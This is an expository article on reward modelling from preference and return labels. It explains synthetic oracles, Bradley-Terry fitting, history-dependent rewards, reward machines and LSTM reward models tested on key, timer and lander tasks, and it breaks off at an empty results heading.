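# Synthetic oracle feedback in reward modelling: state-based and history-dependent ground truth

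## What is reward modelling, and why simulate the human?

Reward modelling is a way to give an artificial agent a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People judge samples of the agent's behaviour, a program learns to predict those judgements, and the agent then trains to earn high predicted scores. The method is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe it as separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

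Human judgements are slow to collect and cost money, so most experiments on reward modelling replace the person with a program called an oracle. The oracle answers using a reward function that the researchers write and hide from the agent.

### A walking robot

A common test case is the Walker, a simulated robot with a torso and two legs. At each time step, the simulator describes the robot with a *state*, which includes its joint angles and speed. The agent chooses an *action*, a set of forces at the joints, and the simulator computes the next state. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, nowadays a neural network. One episode produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions. A *segment* is any short stretch of a trajectory.

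A *reward* is a number that grades one step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. Many algorithms discount this sum by multiplying a reward *h* steps ahead by γ^*h*, with γ a little below 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as taking the reward function as given and looking for the policy with the highest expected return.

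Benchmark robots come with a hand-written reward, called the task reward, which can go wrong even for walking. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, trained a Walker on its task reward, and it got the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they trained it instead on 200 comparisons they made themselves, it used both legs. No benchmark supplies a reward for a task such as scrambling an egg.

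Agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to grade every step. A reward model learns from a small number of human judgements and scores the rest of the experience itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and its procedure is still the template.

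### The loop

The agent acts first, with a policy that starts out random, so the early trajectories show a Walker falling over in various ways. The software then cuts segments from these trajectories and pairs them. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a segment lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the robot. They trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation and report that it hurt performance on some tasks. Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs by uncertainty helped on a harder four-legged robot but gave no extra benefit on the Walker.

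Next, a labeller watches the two clips and picks one, calls a tie, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the pair is discarded. The contractors hired for the 2017 experiments had written instructions, which told them to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. For the Walker, the most important criterion was that the joint where the three limbs meet should move to the right. If the clips were about equal on that, the one with the higher joint was better. The contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average.

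Christiano and colleagues chose both the comparisons and the clip length by trial and error. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Single frames would have required far more comparisons for the same result, while the model learned more from each longer clip but less per frame.

The software then fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far (the next part of this section explains how), and the agent trains on the predicted rewards with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each new batch of labels changes these predictions, which complicates training. The 2017 team chose algorithms that work even when the reward changes. Lee and colleagues instead recomputed the reward of every stored step whenever the model changed, so the agent could reuse its old experience and needed fewer labels.

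The loop then repeats with the improved agent, because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour that resembles what the labeller has seen. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same rally over and over.

### From comparisons to rewards

The labels contain choices and no rewards. To get from one to the other, researchers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write *r̂*(*s*, *a*) for the reward that the model predicts for one step, and *R̂*(σ) for the sum of those predictions over a segment σ, its predicted partial return. The probability that the labeller prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

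$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}, \qquad \hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t).$$

Suppose the reward model's predicted rewards sum to 3 over a clip in which the Walker strides to the right, and to 2 over a clip in which it shuffles. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e² about 7.4, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the stride is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73. Equal sums would give 0.5. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

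Fitting means adjusting the network until the predicted probabilities agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \Big[\mu \ln q + (1-\mu)\ln(1-q)\Big],$$

where *q* is the predicted probability that the labeller prefers segment 1, and μ is 1 if the labeller chose segment 1, 0 if the choice was segment 2, and ½ after a tie. If the labeller picks the stride, this pair adds −ln 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss. If the labeller picks the shuffle, it adds about 1.31, and the next adjustment pushes the rewards in the shuffling clip up and those in the striding clip down. No label reveals which moment of a clip decided the matter. The network has to work that out from many comparisons in which similar moments turn up in different company.

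Only the difference between the sums matters. Sums of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues (2017) therefore rescaled the predictions to a mean of zero and a constant spread. Stretching the scale does change the probabilities, so sums of 6 and 4 give 0.88. The wider the scale, the more reliably the modelled labeller picks the better clip. People also make mistakes when the difference is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was a coin toss, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71.

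### Replacing the person with an oracle

In the same paper Christiano and colleagues ran the loop a second time with what they called a synthetic oracle. Whenever the software would have sent a pair of clips to a contractor, a program looked up the true task reward of each clip and returned the higher one at once. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for methods that learn from preferences, write the rule down:

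$$y = \begin{cases} (1,0) & \text{if } \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s^0_t, a^0_t) > \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s^1_t, a^1_t) \\ (0,1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here *r* is the ground-truth reward, *H* is the segment length, and *y* = (1,0) means that the oracle prefers segment 0. The 2017 oracle returned a tie when the sums were equal, which happened fairly often in video games when neither clip included any scoring. If the true rewards of the two Walker clips are 3 and 2, the oracle prefers the stride every time, rather than 73 times out of 100.

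So the usual set-up fits a model of an unreliable labeller to a labeller that never errs. The labels therefore no longer determine the scale of the rewards, because once the model ranks every pair correctly, scaling up all its rewards always lowers the loss. Researchers have to set the scale some other way. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), which has a synthetic labeller compare imagined trajectories, scales up the labeller's reward until the average preference probability is 0.9.

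An oracle can also provide numerical returns instead of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues tried fitting the reward model directly to the true partial returns of the clips. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. Other experiments use return labels, which give one number for a whole trajectory.

Researchers sometimes modify a benchmark's reward before using it as the ground truth. The standard robot tasks penalise large forces at the joints, which a person watching a video cannot see, so the 2017 team deleted that penalty. They also stopped episodes from ending when the robot fell, because the ending reveals part of the task, and added a penalty for falling to the reward instead. Both changes brought the oracle closer to a human viewer, but the researchers decided what such a viewer would care about.

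### What the substitution buys

Simulating the human saves a modest amount of money on a single training run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human labels for a video game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. The cost of labelling grows with the number of runs. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) tested whether it helps to train a reward model on poor behaviour before anyone labels anything. They ran four algorithms on nine robot tasks, with and without the extra step, and repeated each combination with five random seeds, which made 360 training runs, each with its own comparisons. Simulated teachers can provide these comparisons using only computer time. The paper's test with real people had 16 participants.

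Being able to repeat experiments is also a benefit, because reinforcement learning results vary noticeably between random seeds. In the 2017 robot experiments, the oracle curves average five runs, while the human-label curves show only one. One of the human curves is also uneven because a contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule. An oracle always gives the same pair the same label, so another laboratory can rerun the experiment.

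The reason that matters most for interpreting the results is that an oracle comes with an answer key. Nobody can look up a person's true reward function, as Lee and colleagues point out in *B-Pref*, whereas the oracle's is a few lines of code. Researchers can train one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, score both by the true reward, and divide:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the agent trained on preferences}}{\text{average return of the agent trained on the true reward}}.$$

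If a Walker trained on oracle feedback earns 855 and one trained on the true reward earns 950, the first has a normalised return of 0.9. Using comparisons of this sort, Lee and colleagues reported that a Walker trained with 1,400 oracle answers did as well as one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues used 700 answers and nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight of their robot tasks.

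Researchers can also score the reward model without training an agent on it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe distance measures between reward functions that ignore differences that cannot change the ranking of policies, such as a different scale. If researchers know the true reward, they can tell whether a low return comes from a bad reward model or from an agent that failed to learn from a good one.

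The practice remains common. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from an "oracle teacher" of this kind and then adds errors, as several benchmarks of flawed teachers do. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses simulated ratings for its benchmark comparisons and adds a user study on two robot tasks, in which its method beat an earlier rating-based one despite substantial variation between participants. Muslimani and Taylor call simulated teachers a common protocol, useful because it is efficient and controlled, but they also argue that tests with real people are essential.

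### The same assumption, twice

The oracle's rule and the formula for the predicted preference both add up a quantity that depends on one state and one action at a time. An ordinary oracle experiment therefore builds the state-based assumption into both the labels and the reward model. The labels come from a ground-truth reward that the researchers wrote in the form *r*(*s*, *a*), and the reward model's network takes one step at a time as input, after which the software sums the outputs.

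Because a clip's score is the sum of the scores for its steps, shuffling the steps would not change it. Christiano and colleagues (2017) note in a footnote that leaving out discounting amounts to assuming that the labeller doesn't care when things happen within the clip. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) point out that this design, which they call the de facto standard, assumes that a person watching a video grades every instant independently, gives all instants equal weight and adds up the grades. The 2017 paper also mentions an alternative, in which the reward depends on the whole sequence of observations and is modelled with a recurrent network. For its video games, it used a limited form of history by giving the reward model the last four frames.

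One of the two assumptions can hold without the other. The scripted labeller in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) grades a whole trajectory on three nonlinear descriptions of behaviour, which are not necessarily sums over steps. The experiments still use a state-based network as the reward model, which the paper calls the standard architecture.

Experiments with a synthetic oracle are usually easier than the real problem in one way, because the model can represent the oracle's reward. Proofs about reward learning tend to assume the same of the labeller's true reward, and Kharyal and colleagues list this among their premises. Researchers who pair a state-based oracle with a sufficiently flexible state-based model make this assumption true by design. A good score then shows that the algorithm can find a reward function of this form from a limited number of comparisons.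 Further runs against the same oracle cannot show whether human judgements also have this form.

The one-legged Walker shows why it matters, and why it is not obvious, whether a reward model needs history as input. People walking normally have only one foot on the ground much of the time. Their gait is two-legged because the feet take turns, and whose turn it is depends on which foot came down last, which a single state may not record. Yet the reward model that Lee and colleagues fitted to their 200 human comparisons was state-based, and the robot learned to use both legs. Posture and speed at each instant were evidently enough to distinguish the two gaits.

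## When does a reward depend on history and not only on the state?

Whether a Walker's reward has to take account of which foot came down last depends on what the state already records, so the definitions start there. A reward is state-based, or Markovian, if the current state and action are enough to determine it. The return of a trajectory ξ with *T* steps is then a plain sum:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t).$$

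A reward is history-dependent, or non-Markovian, if the same action in the same state can earn different amounts because of what happened earlier. Early and colleagues put whatever matters about the past into a hidden state *h* and write the return as

$$G(\xi) = R(s_0, a_0, h_1) + R(s_1, a_1, h_2) + \dots + R(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, h_T), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

The function δ updates the hidden state *h* at each step, and *h* starts from the same value *h*₀ in every trajectory. The update comes before the reward, hence the subscript *t*+1. If *R* does not depend on *h*, the second formula reduces to the first.

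The idea is older than reward modelling. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) considered a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. An office with a fresh cup on the desk looks the same whether or not there was a request, so a function of that state alone cannot reward only the requested delivery. They made the reward a function of the whole history of states. Because there are infinitely many histories, they could not list a reward for each, so they specified the rewards with formulas in a logic of the past, with operators such as "previously", "at some point" and "since". One such formula rewards the first delivery after a request and no later one. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), a robot with no record of the requests may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how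 often people ask and how much the coffee costs to make.

### A key and a treasure

Suppose an agent moves between three places: home, a key zone to the left and a treasure zone to the right. The state is the agent's location. A visit to the treasure zone is worth 10 if the agent has already been to the key zone, and nothing otherwise. The agent has time for two loops from home, one in each direction. The hidden state is 0 until the agent reaches the key zone and 1 from then on. (Early and colleagues use a larger version of this task in their experiments.)

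| Step | Key first | *h* after update | Reward | Treasure first | *h* after update | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | home, left | 0 | 0 | home, right | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | key zone, right | 1 | 0 | treasure zone, left | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | home, right | 1 | 0 | home, left | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | treasure zone, left | 1 | 10 | key zone, right | 1 | 0 |
| Return | | | **10** | | | **0** |

Both trajectories contain the same four state–action pairs, once each. A state-based model's sum doesn't depend on order, so the model predicts the same return *c* for both, whatever it has learned.

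With return labels, the squared error over the two trajectories is (10 − *c*)² + (0 − *c*)², which is smallest at *c* = 5, so even the best prediction is off by 5 for each trajectory. With pairwise preferences, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the key-first trajectory is e^*c* / (e^*c* + e^*c*) = 0.5, and the loss stays at ln 2, about 0.69, per comparison. More labels or a bigger network would not help. Training raises the rewards of the steps in the chosen trajectory and lowers the rewards of the same steps in the rejected one, so the two changes cancel.

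The argument holds only if the sum is undiscounted. With γ = 0.9, the two orders have different totals, and a state-based model can match both labels exactly, for instance by assigning a reward of about 32.3 to the step in the key zone, −26.2 to the step in the treasure zone and 0 to the steps at home. An agent trained on those rewards would repeatedly visit the key zone and avoid the treasure.

The agent's policy has the same problem as the reward model. If it sees only the location, it has to choose left with the same probability *p* on both visits to home. It then goes left first and right second with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4, so its expected return is at most 2.5 even if it trains on the true reward. A policy that also sees the hidden state can get 10. Giving the policy a clock would solve this example, because the agent could go left at step 0 and right at step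 2, but a clock is not enough in general. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) that policies with a clock and no memory can keep falling short of the best policy by a fixed amount per episode, however long they train.

### Adding the missing fact to the state

If the state records both the location and whether the agent has the key, the step that earned 10 took place in "treasure zone, with key" and the step that earned nothing in "treasure zone, without key". A reward model can give these two states different numbers, so a sum of state-based rewards fits both labels. The task and the labeller have not changed, so whether a reward counts as history-dependent depends on both the reward and the state description.

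The same step works for every reward in the hidden-state form. Since *h*ₜ, *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ determine the updated hidden state, the pair (*s*, *h*) can serve as a new state with the state-based reward

$$\tilde R\big((s_t, h_t), a_t\big) = R\big(s_t, a_t, \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)\big).$$

Standard algorithms then work unchanged. Bacchus and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for the enlarged problem corresponds to an optimal history-dependent policy for the original one.

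When a language model writes an answer, Kausik and colleagues treat the next token (a word or part of one) as the action and all the text so far as the state. This state contains the whole history of what the model has written, so any fixed judgement of the text is formally state-based, although the reward model still has to learn which parts of the text matter.

In other cases, someone has to choose what history to add to the state. Adding the complete history always suffices over a limited number of steps, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Three locations and two actions allow up to 6²⁰ histories of twenty steps, or about 3.7 quadrillion, while the treasure task needs only one bit. Bacchus and colleagues work through an intermediate case, in which a reward is due when *Q* holds now and *P* held two steps ago. The original problem has four states, one for each combination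 of *P* and *Q* being true or false. Recording whether *P* held at each of the previous two steps would make sixteen states, but the enlarged problem needs only twelve, because when *Q* is false no reward is due and only the more recent value of *P* still matters. A reward that depends on whether *P* held exactly *n* steps ago can require 2^*n* versions of a state. Christiano and colleagues gave their reward model four video frames, which are a fixed-length memory that covers only what is visible in those frames.

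Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives a criterion for the smallest sufficient memory in problems with a fixed number of steps. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them under every plan for the future, and they remain equivalent after every common next step. When the agent is back home after one loop, going right is worth 10 if that loop went to the key zone and 0 if it went to the treasure, so the memory must distinguish these histories. Histories with one and three visits to the key zone can share a memory, because every future plan yields the same reward after either.

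### Reward machines

A reward machine is a hidden state with finitely many values, together with the rules for moving between them. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a finite set *U* of machine states, a starting state *u*₀, a possibly empty set of terminal states, and two functions. The function δᵤ(*u*, σ) gives the next machine state, and δᵣ(*u*) gives the state-based reward function that applies in machine state *u*. The input σ is the set of named events, such as "coffee" or "office", that are true at that step. A separate labelling function detects these events from the raw states and actions.

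Their office robot starts in *u*₀ and moves to *u*₁ when it picks up coffee. Reaching the office in *u*₁ ends the episode with a reward of 1, but reaching it in *u*₀ changes nothing. If the robot steps on a decoration and breaks it, the episode ends without a reward. The treasure task also needs two machine states, one without the key and one with it, whereas any state-based reward needs only one.

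A reward machine has finitely many states, which limits what it can track. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that it can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe, including sequences, loops and conditions. It can reward the third visit to a place, but it cannot keep an unbounded count of visits. Someone also has to provide a labelling function that identifies events. Without an appropriate one, a reward machine cannot represent even a state-based task, as *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out before proposing a version that needs no labelling function.

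A learner can also infer the machine from observed rewards, but noise makes this hard. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) uses a mining task in which the agent must find equipment, then ore, then the market. The reward is 1 for gold, 1.1 for platinum and 0 for the wrong order, and market prices fluctuate. Earlier methods look for a machine that reproduces every observed reward exactly. When the rewards fluctuate, either no such machine exists or the learned one becomes very large because it fits the noise. The stochastic version outputs a probability distribution for each reward, but the learner has to know a bound on the noise, and rewards with different averages must remain distinguishable despite the noise. Human ratings, unlike many sensors, do not come with a stated error tolerance that could supply this bound.

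### Why the general form excludes so little

The hidden-state formula looks like a theory of how people judge behaviour. Without a limit on *h*, it is hardly a theory at all. Take any labeller who could score a trajectory no matter where it stopped. Write *G*ₜ for the score of the first *t* steps, with *G*₀ = 0, and let the hidden state be the complete record so far, so that δ just appends the latest state and action. Now define the reward for each step as the change in the score, *r*ₜ = *G*ₜ₊₁ − *G*ₜ. The sum telescopes, which means that all the intermediate scores cancel:

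$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = (G_1 - G_0) + (G_2 - G_1) + \dots + (G_T - G_{T-1}) = G_T.$$

The record determines both scores in each difference, so the reward has the form *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁).

Suppose a labeller scores a clip by its best moment, and the moments are worth 3, 7 and 5. The scores after each step are 3, 7 and 7. Each reward is the change in score, so the rewards are 3, 4 and 0, which add up to 7. Calculating a reward requires only the highest value before and after the latest step, not the full history. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains agents on objectives other than a sum by adding this kind of information to the state, and a small memory of constant size was enough for every objective it considered. Early and colleagues use the same subtraction to get step-by-step rewards from a network that predicts only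 partial returns.

An experiment therefore cannot show that human scores have the hidden-state form, because every score defined on all prefixes of a trajectory has it. Experiments can test a limit on memory, such as whether one bit or a machine with ten states is enough. The form does exclude labellers who have no fixed score, such as someone who gives the same clip a 6 today and a 4 tomorrow, or someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

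How much feedback a learner needs also depends on the structure of the hidden state. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock, whose hidden state is the sequence of digits entered so far. If a lock with four dials of ten digits each clicks whenever the digits entered so far are correct, a person can find them one at a time, in at most 40 tries. If the lock gives feedback only after the last digit, it can take 10,000 tries. Kausik and colleagues prove that with feedback only at the end, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in tries as the number of dials increases. A return label also comes only at the end, but it is a graded number, which usually gives more information than whether a lock has opened.

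### The hidden state must not affect the world

In the treasure task, the key changes what the agent earns and nothing else. Suppose instead that the treasure is behind a locked door. The key then also determines where the agent can go, and the current location and action no longer predict the next location. Early and colleagues exclude such cases. Their hidden state depends on past states and actions but, for any given action, has no influence on what happens next:

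$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, h_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The agent may still act on what it knows about *h*, for example by turning right once it has the key, because *h* then has its influence through the action. Under this condition, the mathematics is the same whether the hidden state is a key the labeller can see or a mood in the labeller's head.

If the condition fails, the problem is one of general partial observability, in which the agent sees only part of the state that determines what happens. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) likewise separates cases where history can matter for the reward, for the transitions between states, or for both. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of both with a chatbot, since the user's satisfaction and next message each depend on the whole conversation.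 An irritated user types something different and so affects the conversation, whereas a person who labels recorded clips cannot affect what happens in them.

The condition makes learning easier. After every physical step, Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the reward and the next machine state that would have followed from each possible machine state, and train the agent on all of these. A robot that wanders into the office without coffee therefore learns a route it can use later with coffee. The calculation is valid because carrying coffee does not alter the route. It would be wrong for the locked door, because the same move succeeds with the key and fails without it.

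The condition also reduces what the memory has to contain, because a hidden state that tracks events without affecting them needs to account only for rewards. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses a stricter standard for partially observed worlds. Given the current observation and action, the state of a "perfect" reward machine must predict the next observation and the reward as well as the entire history does.

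### Four departures from the standard model

The standard model assumes that each grade depends only on the state, that all grades carry equal weight, that they are simply added together, and that the grading standard stays the same between queries. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

| Departure | How the labeller scores a clip | Example |
|---|---|---|
| History-dependent reward | Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁) | The treasure counts only if the agent has the key |
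| Unequal weighting of moments | Σ *w*ₜ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | The last second counts double |
| Another statistic than the sum | *f*(*R*₀, …, *R*_{*T*−1}) | A clip is as good as its best moment |
| Standards that drift between queries | Σ *R*_*q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) for query number *q* | After fifty clumsy clips, a mediocre one looks good |

Psychologists have proposed several alternatives to the sum, including the peak-end rule, under which people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last. Labellers might also judge regret, the gap between the behaviour they see and the best possible behaviour. Cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and their probabilities, applies to the whole distribution of possible returns rather than to a single trajectory. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024)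 gives the agent its accumulated reward as an extra state variable and leaves the environment's transitions unchanged.

Unequal weighting and the best-moment rule still give every clip one fixed score, so the telescoping argument applies to both and turns them into history-dependent rewards. If a labeller's memory of earlier moments fades by a factor γ at every step, the running score obeys *G*ₜ₊₁ = γ*G*ₜ + *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). It changes at each step by *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − (1 − γ)*G*ₜ, and computing this requires remembering only one number, *G*ₜ. A reward model with memory could therefore fit a forgetful labeller and a labeller who requires the key equally well, so a good fit would not show which one it had learned from.

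Suitable clips can distinguish a history-dependent reward from state-based grades combined by unequal weighting or by taking the best moment. Reversing the order of the key and the treasure changes the score under a history-dependent reward, and usually under unequal weighting, but not under the best-moment rule. Replacing the visit to the key zone with an equally long walk elsewhere separates the first two. The treasure then contributes nothing if it counts only with the key, but as much as before if the labeller merely gives later moments more weight, because its position in the clip hasn't changed.

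Drifting standards need a different remedy because the hidden state in the formula resets with every trajectory. Early and colleagues cite a model in which the labeller's psychological mode changes from one query to the next. Fitting such a model requires the order of the queries, which a dataset of pooled labels may not record. A simple check for drift is to show the labeller the same clip early and late in a session, though it takes many repeats to tell drift from random error.

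The departures also differ in what an agent should do about them. An agent should fetch the key first if the labeller wants that order. But if the labeller has forgotten the first half of a clip, an agent that trains on an accurate model of the resulting labels will neglect the first half of its task. Early and colleagues raise the question of what an agent should do about cognitive biases and leave it to others, but they argue that the reward model has to include the bias whatever the answer.

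## Can a reward model recover a history-dependent oracle?

If a labeller wants an agent to fetch a key before the treasure, the reward model needs memory and has to learn from the labels what to remember. To test whether a reward model can do this, Early and colleagues wrote oracles whose rewards depend on the time or on past events, left that information out of the state, and checked whether the model could reconstruct the rewards. They say the oracles in earlier experiments didn't need such information.

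### Five tasks with something missing from the state

Four of the tasks take place in a unit square. The agent starts in one of two zones and has 100 steps. At each step it moves 0.1 up, down, left or right, or stays still, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 disturbs its position. The state is the agent's two coordinates. The agent earns its reward in a 0.2 by 0.2 treasure zone, and the amount depends on a variable that the coordinates do not reveal. The fifth task, Lunar Lander, has its own simulator.

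| Task | Hidden state | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Number of steps so far | In the treasure zone, −1 up to step 50 and +1 afterwards |
| Moving | Position and velocity of the treasure zone, which slides left and right | +1 in the treasure zone |
| Key | Whether the agent has visited the key zone | In the treasure zone, +1 with the key and 0 without |
| Charger | Charge level, which rises by 0.02 per step in the charging zone, up to 1 | In the treasure zone, the charge level |
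| Lunar Lander | Number of steps on the landing pad so far, up to 50 | First for resting on the pad, later for hovering above it |

The hidden state changes with time regardless of the agent's actions in Timer and Moving, but depends on where the agent has been in Key and Charger. In Charger, the agent must also trade time spent charging against time spent in the treasure zone. An agent that charges to 0.92 and then spends 48 steps in the treasure zone earns 0.92 × 48, or 44.2. If it stops charging at 0.48, it has time for 70 steps there but earns only 33.6. If it keeps charging after the level reaches 1 and leaves only 30 steps for the treasure, it earns 30.

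Lunar Lander adapts a standard benchmark in which a small craft has to land on a pad. Its state contains eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, two for the angle and how fast it is changing, and one for each leg's contact with the ground. In the modified version, the craft should land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, take off again and hover until step 500. Until it has spent 50 steps on the pad, each step with both legs on the pad earns 1. Afterwards, each step with both legs off the ground earns 1, and each step in a zone above the pad earns another 1. In both stages, slow, upright, central flight earns a bonus of up to 0.2. Hovering above the pad therefore earns much more after the 50 steps than before them.

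### Balancing the data

Early and colleagues trained the reward models on fixed datasets collected in advance. For the four tasks in the square, an agent chose its actions at random. To get a wide spread of outcomes, they sorted the trajectories into classes and discarded any whose class was already full, until they had 5,000 for each task. In Key, this produced 1,250 trajectories in which the agent never got the key, 1,250 in which it got the key but did not reach the treasure afterwards, and 2,500 in which it got the key and then reached the treasure. For Timer, they counted the steps in the treasure zone before and after the switch at step 50, which gives 2,601 possible combinations, and kept at most ten trajectories of each.

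Random actions would have taken far too long to produce useful flights in Lunar Lander, so the researchers reused trajectories from agents they had trained on the true reward, keeping 9,762 of 12,000. They concede that this may seem backwards, but argue that it tests the models on purposeful behaviour. It also means the dataset can include examples of the solved task before the reward model has learned what the task is.

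Balancing the data also depends on the hidden state. Sorting Timer trajectories by what happened before and after step 50 requires knowing that step 50 matters. A researcher using human labellers could balance the data only by the labels, after paying for them, or by visible features that might be irrelevant.

### Learning from totals

The oracle labels each trajectory with its return, which is the sum of its step rewards. The learner never receives the step rewards themselves. Learning from such labels is a case of *multiple instance learning*, in which the data come in bags of instances and only the bags have labels. Here each trajectory is a bag and each step is an instance.

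Supermarket receipts pose a similar problem. Suppose a shopper has the totals for several hundred baskets and a list of the items in each, but no prices. If every item has a fixed price, the shopper can work out the prices by comparing baskets. For example, if two baskets differ only by a jar of honey, the difference between their totals is the price of the honey. Now suppose that everything scanned after a loyalty card is half price. The total then depends on the order of scanning, and the shopper has to work out the card's effect as well as the prices.

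A state-based model can represent only the fixed prices. To allow for the card, Early and colleagues search for a reward function *R*′, a memory update δ′ and a starting memory *h*′₀ all at once, and choose the combination with the smallest squared error over the *N* labelled trajectories:

$$\min_{R',\,\delta',\,h'_0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(G(\xi_i)-\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1}R'\big(s_{i,t},a_{i,t},h'_{i,t+1}\big)\Big)^2, \qquad h'_{i,t+1}=\delta'\big(h'_{i,t},s_{i,t},a_{i,t}\big).$$

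A trajectory's total return doesn't show when the agent earned its reward. A model with enough memory could record each step in the treasure zone, count timesteps until the episode ends and assign the entire return to the last step. It would predict every return correctly while getting almost every step reward wrong. The researchers therefore measured the error in both the predicted return and the predicted step rewards on held-out trajectories. They could measure the second error only because they had the oracle's step rewards to compare against.

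Other kinds of label narrow down when the reward occurs. Corazza and colleagues give their learner a noisy reward at every step. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* studies an intermediate case, in which a reward applies to a sequence of actions within the trajectory, such as the actions that complete one driving task.

### Four reward models

All four models start with a feature extractor, a small network that turns each step into a list of numbers called features. They end with a head network that turns a list of numbers into a prediction. The baseline is the standard state-based model, whose head receives only the current step's features.

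The other three models contain an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and learns how to update it. This list is the model's version of the hidden state.

The *embedding-space LSTM*, an existing design, processes the whole trajectory and passes only the final memory to the head, which predicts the return. It doesn't produce step rewards, so Early and colleagues calculate them afterwards. They apply the head to the memory after each step to get a provisional return, and take the change from the previous provisional return as that step's reward.

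The subtraction has a precedent in *Align-RUDDER* (2020), which follows Arjona-Medina and colleagues in defining step rewards as differences between successive predictions of the return. In the embedding-space LSTM, though, training uses only the head's output at the end of a trajectory, so its earlier outputs need not be sensible partial returns.

The *instance-space LSTM* corrects this. Its head turns the memory at each step into a reward, and the model sums these rewards to predict the return. Training on the error in the predicted return therefore directly adjusts the predicted step rewards.

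The last model adds a *skip connection*, which sends the features of the current step directly to the head alongside the memory. The memory then has to hold only the relevant history, and not current information such as the agent's position.

How much this helps depends on the size of the memory, which was two numbers in every experiment. The researchers knew this was enough because the Moving task needs a position and a velocity, and the other tasks need one number each. It also let them plot the memory on a page. But the small memory puts the instance-space LSTM at a disadvantage. In Lunar Lander, its head receives only two numbers, while the head of the model with the skip connection receives 66. A larger memory might have reduced the gap between the two models. With human labels, nobody would know the right size in advance.

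### How well the models recovered the rewards

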